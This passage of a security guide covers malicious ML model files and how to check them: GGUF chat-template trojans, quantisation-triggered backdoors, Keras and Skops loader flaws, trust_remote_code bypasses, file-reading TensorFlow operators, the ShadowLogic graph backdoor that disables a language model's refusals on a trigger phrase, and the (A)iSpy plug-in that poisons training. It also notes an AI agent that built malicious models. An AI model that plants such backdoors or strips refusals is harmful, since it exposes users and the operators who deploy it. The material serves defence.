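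Antivirus programs and pickle scanners detected nothing. One reason may be that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick also found a copy of one timdedid model still available on Ollama on 29 November.

Besides reading the template, a user can replace it with a reviewed one through llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks for suspicious templates and for data after the last tensor without running the model. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights. The tool is new, and KIberblick advises reading its code before using it. Mir2k changed the templates after uploading the models, so a team should also record the exact version it reviewed and check any update.

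### Altered weights and code in other files

A safetensors file can hold weights that an attacker edited earlier. The PoisonGPT model, for example, would name the wrong first man on the moon whatever file format it was saved in.

An attacker can even hide the bad behaviour until someone converts the model. Most GGUF files contain *quantised* weights, which the publisher has rounded to save space. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, as 1.6 and 2.4 both round to 2. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that exploits this rounding to make a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves after quantisation. The attack worked on three popular language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. In one scenario, it raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. A user who tests the original safetensors model and then quantises it should therefore test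 the quantised version too.

Code may also be in another file in the same repository. The fake Privacy Filter repository, for example, kept its malicious code in a script called `loader.py`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository had over 200,000 downloads and was among the most popular on the site before Hugging Face removed it. The AI agent that built malicious models in the ARTEX campaign also published one that relied only on repository code. Someone who wants only the weights should download the safetensors file alone and get the architecture from a trusted library.

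### Keras and Skops: JSON that chooses functions

Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, describe a model in JSON. Unlike the safetensors header, this JSON names Python objects for the loader to create.

A Keras model is a series of *layers*, most of which are standard parts of the library. A *Lambda layer* instead runs a Python function supplied by the developer, such as one that doubles each number. Keras can save the function's compiled code inside the model file, or just the name of an existing function. Loading a stranger's model that contains a Lambda layer can therefore run the stranger's code.

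To reduce this risk, Keras 2.13 added *safe mode*, which is on by default. It refuses to load code saved in Lambda layers, but at first it didn't properly restrict functions that a file referred to only by name. JFrog's *Keras model with Custom Layers calling malicious functions* reports that models naming malicious functions loaded even with safe mode on. Keras has since tightened its checks.

Skops relies more on the user. Its function `get_untrusted_types` lists the types in a file that skops doesn't trust by default. The user reviews them and passes the acceptable ones to the loader, which refuses the rest.

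In their 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in these protections. Each allowed a malicious file to run code.

| Software | Cause | Identifier | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted almost any Python function that the file named as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 | 3.9 |
| Keras | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | In place by 3.11.3 |
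| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on models in the older HDF5 format, and Keras gave no warning | CVE-2025-9905 | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which of its attributes the file requested | CVE-2025-54413 | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | The loader checked a function's full name but used only part of it | CVE-2025-54412 | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A tool for writing model documentation switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a ZIP archive | CVE-2025-54886 | 0.13.0 |

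The second flaw shows how hard such a list is to get right. After the first report, Keras's developers allowed imports only from a small set of trusted modules, mostly Keras itself. But Keras contains functions that change security settings and load other models, which an attacker could use. The developers then had to restrict which Keras objects a file could name.

When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it, explaining that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it anyway. Many users may not have benefited, because even after version 3.9 was released, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

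The risk comes from letting a file choose among many functions, not from JSON itself. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, has JSON files that contain no executable code, because the library supplies the whole structure of the model.

### How much users trust the word "safe"

In the survey mentioned earlier, Digregorio and colleagues also showed the 53 participants pairs of short Python scripts that differed in one security setting, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each script.

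| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

With safe mode on, eight people still worried about code execution, and four of them were security specialists. Of the 44 participants from other fields, 40 were not worried, although the flaws in the previous table show that safe mode could fail.

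The survey doesn't prove that the word "safe" caused the difference. The two settings work differently, and participants knew that the PyTorch option would require them to get the model's code separately, which may have made them more cautious. A better test would show people the same setting under two names. The researchers also recruited a small sample, through social media and personal contacts.

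Digregorio and colleagues have stronger evidence that a "safe" label can mislead. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded demonstrations to Hugging Face with its permission. Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. PickleScan also missed a malicious pickle file with the extension `.skops`, but detected the same file when it had a usual pickle extension.

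### Code that ran with `trust_remote_code` off

Many safetensors models need Python code from their repository, and the `trust_remote_code` setting is meant to stop that code from running without the user's consent. In 2026, researchers disclosed several ways to bypass the setting in the Hugging Face libraries Transformers (mainly for language models) and Diffusers (for generating images, video and audio).

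| Flaw | Affected software | Cause | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the `kernels` package installed | Loading ran a payload from the model's configuration file | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The loader turned an empty setting into a filename and ran any file with that name | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | The repository could change between the check and the download | 0.38.0 |
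| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Some ways of loading avoided the check, including one that used a local copy | 0.38.0 |

SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports that the vulnerable Transformers versions were downloaded about 232 million times in six months. That figure overstates how many people were at risk, because the flaw also required the `kernels` package, and one user or automated system may download a library many times.

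All three Diffusers flaws arose because the library made two requests to the hub when it loaded a model. It checked for custom code after the first request and ran code after the second, so code that appeared only in the second escaped the check. According to The Hacker News, researchers Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of Zafran Labs described the flaws.

To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository between the two requests. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, puts that gap at about 0.3 seconds and notes that the attack worked only on a first download. If a model had 10,000 first downloads a day, spread evenly, one change would catch about 0.035 users on average (10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400), so an attacker would need around 29 changes to expect one victim. The flaw was therefore poorly suited to attacking a particular person, but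 a patient attacker who controlled a popular repository could have used it.

Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, runs the check when it loads the code. Requesting one fixed revision of a repository should also prevent the timing attack, because both requests then get the same files.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes another problem in Transformers. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 can save a Python file from the repository before asking for the user's consent. If the user refuses, the library doesn't run the file but leaves it in the cache, where a later load that the user does trust might run it. As of 1 September, CERT/CC had no fix to recommend and advised users to inspect or clear the cache.

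Leaving `trust_remote_code` off still helps because it blocks the simplest attack. But before loading a model from a stranger, the user should also update both libraries, download the files and look for unexpected `.py` files. The Diffusers maintainers recommend looking in the subfolders too.

### Converting a pickle file to safetensors

If a publisher offers only a pickle file, the user can convert it to safetensors. Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* describes the company's online tool, the Convert Space, which does this for models on the hub. Conversion can itself be dangerous because the converter has to load the pickle file first.

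Suppose a Sleepy Pickle payload is hidden in a checkpoint for the linear regression, and the converter uses an unrestricted loader:

1. The pickle machine rebuilds the genuine weights, *a* = 2 and *c* = 1.
2. The payload changes *c* to 3 in memory.
3. The converter saves *a* = 2 and *c* = 3 as a safetensors file.

The converted file contains no code for a scanner to find, and its digest is valid because the user computed it after the payload altered the model. Every computer that loads the file gets the altered model. The payload could also attack the computer that does the conversion.

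The 2023 audit found this mistake in the safetensors project's own conversion script, which opened PyTorch files without restrictions. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. The script in a copy of the Convert Space on Hugging Face goes further and turns on PyTorch's `weights_only` option. Users can do the same in a few lines:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

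weights = torch.load("model.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
if "state_dict" in weights:
    weights = weights["state_dict"]
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors")
```

The `if` statement handles checkpoints that store the weights in a larger dictionary along with training settings. The code sets `weights_only=True` explicitly in case the installed version of PyTorch is old.

A careful conversion has these steps:

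1. Save an untouched copy of the pickle file and record its digest.
2. On a disposable machine without network access, install PyTorch 2.10 or later, which fixes the known flaws in the restricted loader.
3. Run the code above. If the loader refuses the file, do not turn the restriction off. Review the refused callables first, or ask the publisher for a file that contains only weights.
4. Compare the numbers in the new file with the raw numbers in the untouched copy.
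5. Record the new file's digest and keep the pickle file away from any software that might load it by mistake.

The comparison in step 4 doesn't need a trusted release, because a user can read the raw numbers in a modern checkpoint's ZIP archive without running the pickle program. In the example, the archive still contains 1.0 for *c*, while the altered safetensors file contains 3.0. For an ordinary checkpoint, the bytes of each converted tensor should match one block in the archive. Tensors that share a block or that the converter saved in a different number type need a more careful comparison.

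This check is especially useful if a model loads only with restrictions turned off and the user converts it in a sandbox. The user should then run the comparison on a different machine, using the copy from step 1, because a payload could alter both the original file and any comparison run on the same machine.

A match rules out a weight swap during conversion, unless the pickle program exchanged two blocks of the same size. The user can check for this by reading the program's listing and matching each tensor's name to its block. Neither check can detect weights that the publisher altered before saving the checkpoint.

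## Checking the operators in a model's graph

ONNX files, TensorFlow SavedModels and files for LiteRT (Google's runtime for phones and small devices, formerly TensorFlow Lite) contain a model's graph of operations as well as its weights, unlike safetensors files. Whoever wrote the file chose every operation, so the graph may read private files, call a third party's code or hide a backdoor.

### How a runtime executes a graph

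A graph file contains a list of *nodes*. Each node has the name of an operator, the names of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes settings called *attributes*. If an output of one node has the same name as an input of another, an *edge* connects them and data flows from the first to the second. The file also holds the weights as named arrays, which nodes use as inputs.

The linear regression from earlier sections, written as *y = Wx + b* with *W* = 2 and *b* = 1, has two nodes:

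| Node | Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `MatMul` | *W*, *x* | *p* |
| 2 | `Add` | *p*, *b* | *y* |

For *x* = 4, the first node gives 8 and the second gives 9.

The file contains the word `MatMul` but no code for multiplying matrices. The runtime has that code and finds it by name. TensorFlow's *Custom operators*, a guide for LiteRT developers, describes the process:

1. The runtime looks up each operator's name in a table of registered functions. If a name is missing, it stops with an error.
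2. While loading the model, it calls a set-up function once for each node.
3. When the size of the input changes, it calls a second function for each node, which checks the shapes and reserves memory.
4. For every prediction, it goes through the graph and calls each node's main function.

A graph can therefore do only what the runtime's operators can do. Attackers have three ways to use them:

| What the attacker adds to the graph | What else the attack needs | Who suffers most |
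|---|---|---|
| Built-in operators that reach files or the network | Nothing | Whoever runs the model |
| A custom operator | The operator's library, installed and registered on the victim's computer | Whoever runs the model |
| Ordinary operators that form a backdoor | Nothing | People who rely on the model's answers |

### TensorFlow operators that reach files and the network

ONNX's operators are mathematical, but TensorFlow also has many for loading training data, saving checkpoints and printing messages, and a SavedModel can contain them. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* warns about two obvious ones, `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, which an attacker can use to steal or overwrite files. Scanners look for these names, so researchers searched for operators that have similar abilities but less revealing names.

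Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for *persistent* functions, which TensorFlow saves as part of a model, and found 1,083. They used a language model to classify what each could do, then built four demonstration attacks with 20 of them. One leaked a file, one revealed the computer's IP address, one ran arbitrary code and one gave the attacker a command line. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the four.

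*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) describes a similar search of TensorFlow 2.18.0 by an AI agent that read the source code. The agent looked for functions that could read or write files, or send or receive data, though their usual purpose was something else. Some of the functions it found normally load a dataset, fill a lookup table or help with debugging. A scanner that compares names with a denylist won't flag a debugging operator that isn't on the list, even if that operator can send data to another computer.

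Nabeel and Starov wrote two small demonstration models, one to steal a file and one to download malware. These are weaker evidence than the attacks by Zhu and colleagues. The demonstrations' printed code calls a Python function from inside the graph, and TensorFlow doesn't save the body of such a function with the model, so the examples would probably fail on a computer that lacked the original code.

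### Detecting misused operators

Ali and Case later ran newer scanners on the four attacks by Zhu and colleagues. ModelScan flagged two of them for containing operators that call another computer. Its developers may have added checks for those operators after Zhu and colleagues contacted them. ModelAudit flagged all four for containing operators that save and restore checkpoints.

Ali and Case did not count any of these as detections, because both scanners raise the same alarm for harmless models with the same operators. An operator's name shows what it can do, but not what the model uses it for.

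ModelShield caught all four attacks by watching the model as it ran. Digregorio and colleagues report that RE-MOAT did too, and they note that attacks of this kind act during inference.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest checking the file paths and network addresses that the graph's operators use. For example, reading a vocabulary file from the model's own folder is normal, but reading a login key is not. This check is harder if other operators assemble the path while the model runs, because the complete path then does not appear in the model file.

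Nabeel and Starov suggest giving the graph to a language model, which would work in three steps:

1. It identifies every operator that could read, write, send or receive data.
2. It looks for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file and sending data.
3. It judges whether the model is malicious and explains why.

They published no detection or false-alarm rate for this method, and they still recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox.

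No one has reported finding such an attack on a public hub, but the evidence is limited. Only about 1,160 (0.8%) of the 145,000 models in Ali and Case's spring scan were TensorFlow or Keras models. The scan found no malicious models among them, so the true share is unlikely to be above about 1 in 390. This assumes that ModelShield would have recognised every malicious model.

### "Models are programs": the argument about TensorFlow's policy

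Because TensorFlow's developers regard models as programs, they tell users to run untrusted ones in a sandbox. They don't count harm from a malicious model as a vulnerability in TensorFlow, so they accept a report of a memory error in an operator, for instance, only if an attacker can exploit the error through a benign model. They write that there are "no good ways to detect malicious models".

One argument for this policy is that the dangerous operators also have legitimate uses, so blocking them by name would block harmless models too, as Ali and Case's results show. A partial filter could also give users false confidence, as Keras's safe mode did before its developers fixed the flaws. A sandbox limits the damage even from operators that no one has yet thought of misusing.

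The main argument against it is that many users see a SavedModel as data. Even Nabeel and Starov call the format "inherently more secure than pickle". This is true in that the file can't carry arbitrary Python code, but the description could easily falsely reassure someone who hasn't read TensorFlow's security policy.

Google already restricts operators in LiteRT, which can run TensorFlow operators only if they are on an allowlist. A model that only makes predictions rarely needs to write files or contact other computers, so TensorFlow could offer a loading option that blocks operators with those abilities, whether or not their use is malicious.

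The policy is good advice for users, but it is a weaker reason for TensorFlow to let every downloaded model use every operator. The remark about detection is also partly out of date, since ModelShield and RE-MOAT caught all four published attacks. But catching four attacks is too little evidence to justify running an unfamiliar SavedModel without a sandbox.

### What a custom operator needs before it can run

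A model file can name a custom operator, but the operator's code must come from somewhere else. According to ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators*, a developer usually compiles the operator into a library, such as a `.dll` file on Windows or a `.so` file on Linux. The user's program must then register that library with the *session*, the object that loads and runs the model.

If the program hasn't registered the operator, the model won't load. ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions* explains that the runtime needs a description of the operator when it loads the model. LiteRT behaves similarly. In TensorFlow's guide, a model uses an arctangent operator called `Atan`, which LiteRT lacks. The interpreter stops with the message "Encountered unresolved custom op: Atan" until the developer writes and registers the operator.

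The dangerous step is installing and registering a custom operator library. ONNX Runtime calls the library's registration function before it opens the model, so a malicious library can run code before the model is loaded. LiteRT calls a custom operator's set-up function while loading the model, before the first prediction.

An operator outside TensorFlow's standard set can run its code only if its library is present, but scanner reports often leave this out. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* says that the company's scanner, Guardian, flags every SavedModel with such an operator, and that the operator will execute code when someone uses the model. The report's advice also says that the code runs on loading, which contradicts its explanation that this threat begins at inference.

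Many of these alarms will be harmless. TensorFlow Text, a Google library for splitting text into tokens, supplies its own operators, which TensorFlow's guide uses as an example of custom operators. ONNX Runtime has built-in *contrib operators*, which are not part of the ONNX standard but need no extra library. A tool that checks a graph only against the standard list would flag those too.

Another report from Palo Alto Networks concerns LiteRT files that contain TensorFlow's `ReadFile`. The operator's code comes from Google, but it can run only if the runtime includes an additional library of TensorFlow operators, according to Google's *Select TensorFlow operators*. On Android, adding this library increases an app's size from 561 KB to 8.0 MB in Google's example, so developers have a reason to leave it out. In Python, the library comes automatically with the full TensorFlow package. The same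 LiteRT file may therefore be more dangerous on a developer's laptop than on a phone.

The operator must also be on the allowlist in Google's *Supported Select TensorFlow operators*. The allowlist changes often, so a user should look up the flagged operator in the version of the list that matches the installed runtime.

| Alarm | When it describes a real risk |
|---|---|
| File or network operator in a SavedModel | Whenever the user runs the model, because TensorFlow already has the code |
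| Unknown operator in a SavedModel | If the program has loaded a library that supplies the operator |
| Custom operator in an ONNX file | If the program has registered a library that supplies the operator |
| Custom operator in a LiteRT file | If the developer has added the operator to the program |
| TensorFlow file operator in a LiteRT file | If the runtime includes TensorFlow's operators and this one is on the allowlist |

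A model won't run if a library it needs is missing, so an attacker can use the missing library as a pretext to offer one. The risk becomes a serious concern rather than a theoretical one if the repository contains a compiled library or the model page tells users to install an unfamiliar package. In either case, the user should get the operator from its original developer or choose another model.

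If the program already registers a trusted library, the attacker can choose the data and settings that the library's operators receive. These can include an entire model. In an example from ONNX Runtime's guide, a custom operator runs an image-recognition model stored in its node's attributes in the format of OpenVINO, Intel's runtime. A list of the ONNX graph's operators would show only a single node, so the user must extract the inner model to inspect it.

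### ShadowLogic: a backdoor made of ordinary operators

A graph can contain only standard calculations and still have a backdoor. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this in two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers edited each model's ONNX graph so that a secret phrase in the prompt switched off the model's trained refusal of harmful requests.

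The attack builds on research by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal values. Changing the values along that direction makes the model much more likely to comply. ShadowLogic adds a condition to the graph that makes this change only when the secret phrase is present.

The team tested the models on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests:

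| Model | Harmful requests answered before the change | Answered after the change, with the secret phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 70% |

The added operators increased the response time by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond response, which is too little for a user to notice. The original weights stayed the same, and the only new numbers were a few constants in the graph. The researchers describe ordinary answers as visually indistinguishable from the original model's, but they report no benchmark scores, so quality may have dropped slightly.

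This attack matters when someone else operates the model, since anyone with their own copy of an open model can remove its refusals directly. For example, a company might download an altered ONNX file and use it in a public chatbot. The company's tests would show normal refusals, but an outsider who knows the trigger phrase could get harmful answers from the chatbot.

Other edits could harm users more directly. Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which a trigger phrase made Phi-3 mini produce a fixed sentence, and another in which an image model failed to recognise a particular person. The image model's backdoor survived further training. Schulz and colleagues expect backdoors in language models to survive it too, but did not test this.

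Neither the ONNX format nor ONNX Runtime includes a check for altered graphs. A model with an added condition is still valid, so it loads without an error. Scanners that search for dangerous functions find none, and a system-call monitor such as ModelShield detects only normal calculation.

### Why a digest of the weights misses an added branch

The small graph for *y = Wx + b* shows what a weight check leaves out. Suppose that an attacker adds two nodes and two constants, *t* = 7 and *z* = 0:

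| Node | Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `MatMul` | *W*, *x* | *p* |
| 2 | `Add` | *p*, *b* | *q* |
| 3 | `Equal` | *x*, *t* | *f* |
| 4 | `Where` | *f*, *z*, *q* | *y* |

`Equal` tests whether *x* is 7. `Where` then returns *z* if the test is true and *q* if false. For *x* = 4, the altered graph still gives 9, but for *x* = 7 it gives 0 instead of 15. Someone who tests the model with the numbers 0 to 5 finds no difference.

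A digest makes the comparison quick. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the digest be the sum of the bytes it covers. As 32-bit numbers, *W* = 2 is the bytes 0, 0, 0 and 64, and *b* = 1 is the bytes 0, 0, 128 and 63. The operator names are also bytes, since each letter has a numerical code.

| What the digest covers | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | 64 | 64 |
| *b* | 191 | 191 |
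| Names of the operators | 857 | 1,868 |

The weights match, but the graph doesn't. A real check needs a hash function such as SHA-256, because an attacker could easily change the data without changing a simple sum. No one knows a practical way to change the data without changing its SHA-256 hash.

The digest must also cover more than the operators' names, because an attacker can change the result by connecting the same operators differently or by changing an attribute or a constant.

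Checking only the graph misses changes to the weights. Rahaman and colleagues altered the weights of ResNet-18, an image-recognition model, and compared its ONNX graph with the original. Both had the same 49 nodes in the same order, 42 stored arrays with matching shapes, and a file size of 42.65 MB.

| Check | Branch added to the graph | Weights altered |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the original weights | Same | Different |
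| Digest of the graph without its weights | Different | Same |
| Digest of every file in the model | Different | Different |

Large ONNX models usually store their weights in separate files, because a single Protocol Buffers file can't exceed 2 GB. A digest of the `.onnx` file then covers the graph but not the weights, so the user needs a digest for each file. A digest is useful only if the user can compare it with a trustworthy one, usually one that the original publisher signed or recorded.

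### Comparing a graph with a trusted export

Schulz and colleagues recommend a public registry of graph digests for well-known models, with an automatic check against it whenever a company deploys a model. This would work well for people who run a published file unchanged, but much less well for anyone who exports or optimises a model themselves. Different versions of an export tool can produce different graphs from the same model, and therefore different digests.

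Optimising a graph can also change its behaviour by accident. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 models in which about 9% of the ONNX optimiser's runs crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification models changed in accuracy. A mismatch after optimisation is weak evidence of an attack, so it is better to compare the graphs before optimising them.

If the digests differ, the user can compare the graphs node by node. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in model structure, lists three warning signs: extra layers that switch parts of the model on or off, a direct path from input to output that skips the rest of the model, and custom operators that the original source code doesn't contain. According to the survey, this kind of comparison takes few resources and is good at finding obvious changes, but often misses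 logic that is disguised or spread through the model.

That limitation applies mostly when an analyst has only a general idea of the architecture to compare the graph against. If the analyst exports the original model with the same tool, version and settings, the two graphs should match almost exactly. Even a disguised branch needs extra nodes, constants or connections, which the analyst can notice without understanding what they do.

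ShadowLogic shows why searching a graph for conditions is no substitute for comparing it with a trusted export. The paper's introduction says the team disguised the condition as matrix multiplication, but its method section describes ONNX's explicit `If` operator. A search for `If` would find only the second version, while a comparison would find both. The paper also says that the added constants and nodes reveal the attack.

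Someone who can get the original weights and export them should use that export instead of the downloaded graph. Comparing the two is still useful for investigating a suspicious file, or for checking that nobody has altered a deployed copy since its release.

### A checklist for graph files

**List the operators.** This doesn't require running the model. The following Python code counts the operators in an ONNX file, including those inside branches and reusable functions:

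```python
from collections import Counter
import onnx

def operators(part):
    for node in part.node:
        yield node.domain or "standard", node.op_type
        for attribute in node.attribute:
            for branch in [attribute.g, *attribute.graphs]:
                yield from operators(branch)

model = onnx.load("model.onnx", load_external_data=False)
counts = Counter()
for part in [model.graph, *model.functions]:
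    counts.update(operators(part))
print(counts)
```

The code prints each operator's name and its *domain*, which labels the group that defines it. Standard operators appear as "standard" or under a domain that starts with `ai.onnx`. Contrib operators usually appear under `com.microsoft`. Any other domain points to a custom operator, and the user should find out which library supplies it. For the altered regression, the code lists `MatMul`, `Add`, `Equal` and `Where`, but a linear regression does not need `Equal` or `Where`.

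For a SavedModel, the user should make a similar list of operators from `saved_model.pb`, covering the functions stored in that file as well as the main graph. The user should find out why the model needs any operator that reads or writes files, or sends or receives data. An operator's name may not reveal these abilities, so the user should look up unfamiliar ones in TensorFlow's documentation. If any operators remain unexplained, the user should run the model only in the kind of sandbox described earlier and include predictions in the test.

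A check of the graph should compare the operators, their attributes, the connections and the constants with those in a trusted export. Node names can differ between harmless exports, so a difference in names alone is not suspicious. The weights need their own comparison.

The user should find each `If`, `Where` and `Loop` and trace its condition back to the values that determine it. A branch is not suspicious in itself, since some language models in ONNX format use an `If` to separate the first step of generating an answer from later steps.

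A user can test each condition by adding it to the graph's outputs and running the model on many ordinary inputs. Schulz and colleagues and Rahaman and colleagues both add outputs in this way to read a model's internal values. A condition that never changes is worth investigating. In the altered regression, `Equal` is false for every input from 0 to 5. Tracing its inputs leads to the constant 7, and when both graphs are run with *x* = 7, one returns 15 and the other returns 0. In a language model, the constants may be token numbers, which the user can convert back to text and try as a prompt.

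This test fails if the attacker has disguised the condition as ordinary arithmetic, because there is no obvious branch to query. If there is also no trusted export to compare with, the user should ask the publisher for the original weights and the code for the architecture, and export the model again.

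## Securing the runtime and its plug-ins

A model can give altered answers even when its files match the publisher's digests, because its output also depends on the runtime. Runtimes load third-party plug-ins, and some programs that serve large language models accept Python objects over a network. An attacker can exploit either the plug-ins or the network connection without changing the model file.

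### Why runtimes accept outside code

The runtime supplies the code for a graph's operators, and the fastest code for multiplying matrices differs from chip to chip. ONNX Runtime therefore assigns parts of the graph to *execution providers*, libraries that each run operators on particular hardware. Contributors once added providers to ONNX Runtime's own source code. In 2026 the project deprecated that method and recommended separate plug-ins, according to its *Update docs for adding an execution provider*. Users will therefore probably get more of this code from packages that ONNX Runtime's developers have not reviewed.

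ONNX Runtime's *Developing a Plugin Execution Provider Library* explains how a plug-in comes to run part of a model:

1. The application registers the plug-in's library, and ONNX Runtime calls a function in it, as it does with a custom operator library.
2. When the application opens a model, ONNX Runtime passes the graph to the plug-in, which reports the operators it supports.
3. The plug-in supplies the code for the operators that ONNX Runtime assigns to it.
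4. ONNX Runtime calls that code for every prediction.

A malicious plug-in could take over the `Add` operator in *y = Wx + b*, with *W* = 2 and *b* = 1. The plug-in's version adds correctly unless its first input is 14, when it returns 0. The model then gives the correct output of 9 for *x* = 4, but 0 instead of 15 for *x* = 7. In the previous section, an extra branch in the graph had the same effect, and a digest of the graph exposed it. Here the graph and weights are unchanged, so their digests still match.

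The parts of a model that outside code can reach differ between runtimes:

| Runtime | What the outside code can reach |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, making predictions | The graph, and the data entering and leaving the operators that the plug-in runs |
| ONNX Runtime, training | Also the gradients and weights, just before each update |
| TensorRT | Only the inputs that the plug-in's own operator declares |
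| PyTorch | No plug-in interface gives a view of every tensor, but code in the same program can attach hooks that read and change values and gradients |

These interface limits are not security barriers, because a plug-in is ordinary compiled code running inside the user's program. A malicious one can also open files or contact a server. Rahaman and colleagues limited (A)iSpy, their malicious plug-in, to tensor operations because monitoring tools can detect a new connection or process.

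### One poisoned image during training

(A)iSpy is a *graph optimiser*, an extension that rewrites a graph, normally to make it faster. Its main experiment concerns backdoors planted through training data. If an attacker slips a single altered image into a large data set, the model normally learns almost nothing from it. The plug-in finds that image and makes the model learn from it repeatedly:

1. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a white square, to an image and gives it a wrong label. The attacker also adds a faint noise pattern, which the plug-in can recreate from a shared secret number.
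2. During training, the plug-in compares every image with the pattern.
3. When it finds a match, it removes the noise, stores the image and inserts it into the next 200 batches. It also multiplies the gradients of those batches by 5.
4. After the victim releases the model, the attacker submits images that contain the trigger.

The comparison in step 2 multiplies the image by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and averages the results. For example, a four-pixel image (3, 3, 5, 5) and the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) give an average of 0. If the attacker adds 0.05 times the pattern, the image becomes (3.05, 2.95, 5.05, 4.95) and the average becomes 0.05. In a real image the signal is spread across thousands of pixels, so it survives cropping and colour changes that would destroy a mark in any one pixel.

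Rahaman and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger on ResNet-18, with one poisoned image in each data set. The table shows how often the model gave a triggered image the attacker's chosen label.

| Data set | White square, no plug-in | White square, with plug-in | Slight warping, no plug-in | Slight warping, with plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
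| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's introduction claims over 97% on all three data sets, but its results support that only for CIFAR-10. The stated settings also seem inconsistent. Repeating an image 200 times and multiplying its gradient by 5 amplifies it 1,000 times, which according to the paper raises the poisoned share from 0.02% to 20%. But one image among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 0.002%, so the share would reach only 2%. The "single sample" runs may have used a smaller training set, more repeats or more than one image.

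The large effect is still convincing because the same poisoned data did almost nothing without the plug-in. Searching the training data is also a poor defence. Two filters that look for poisoned images caught 80% to 100% of them when they made up 5% of the data, but both missed the poisoned image when there was only one.

The attack works only if the victim installs the package, the marked image gets into the victim's training data, and the attacker can submit images to the finished model. The ONNX Runtime version also wraps the user's training object and intercepts a core training function, which an execution provider doesn't normally do. Its results exactly matched those of the Python version, but both versions started from the same saved models and used the same random seed, so the match shows that the attack works inside ONNX Runtime but is not an independent replication.

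### Leaking the training settings

(A)iSpy can also leak the settings that a company used to train a model, such as the learning rate and batch size, which can take weeks of computing to find. The plug-in and the attacker use the same preset list of possible values, so five settings fit into 14 bits. The plug-in then hides those bits in one of two places.

If the company will publish the weights, the plug-in spreads each bit across tiny changes to 1,024 of them. The attacker recovered every bit in all 57 runs, which covered five language models with up to 7 billion weights each. The bits also survived further training and the removal of half the weights.

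If the company will offer the model only through a chat service, the plug-in adds question-and-answer pairs to the last stage of training. Each setting has its own harmless-looking question, and the model's answer contains an ordinary word that stands for that setting's value. Nine questions were enough to recover the settings.

The value of the stolen settings is less certain. For LLaMA-2-7B on one data set, the best settings gave a perplexity of 11.0 (lower is better), against 385.4 for comparison settings that Rahaman and colleagues chose at random. A competent rival would probably do much better than 385.4, since the model scored 24.6 with no further training.

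Five malware scanners flagged none of (A)iSpy's compiled files. This is weak evidence about the scanners' quality, because none of their public rules covered malicious graph optimisers. A harder test used a classifier trained on each layer's timing and activity in 300 runs, half of them during an attack. The classifier was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Changing the answers of a finished model

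The inference experiments matter more to someone who only runs a downloaded model, because they do no training that an attacker could corrupt. These experiments are smaller and appear in the paper's appendix. In one, a TensorRT plug-in received ResNet-18's class scores for a CIFAR-10 image. When a detector found the trigger in the image, the plug-in raised the score of the attacker's chosen class. This worked on 94.3% of triggered images without changing the model's weights.

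TensorRT runs a plug-in only where the compiled model includes the plug-in's operator, so the attacker must both get the library installed and influence how the victim compiles or starts the model. The plug-in also needs the mapping from outputs to classes. Rahaman and colleagues did not report an attack of this kind on a language model, where it would be harder to turn one raised score into a useful false answer.

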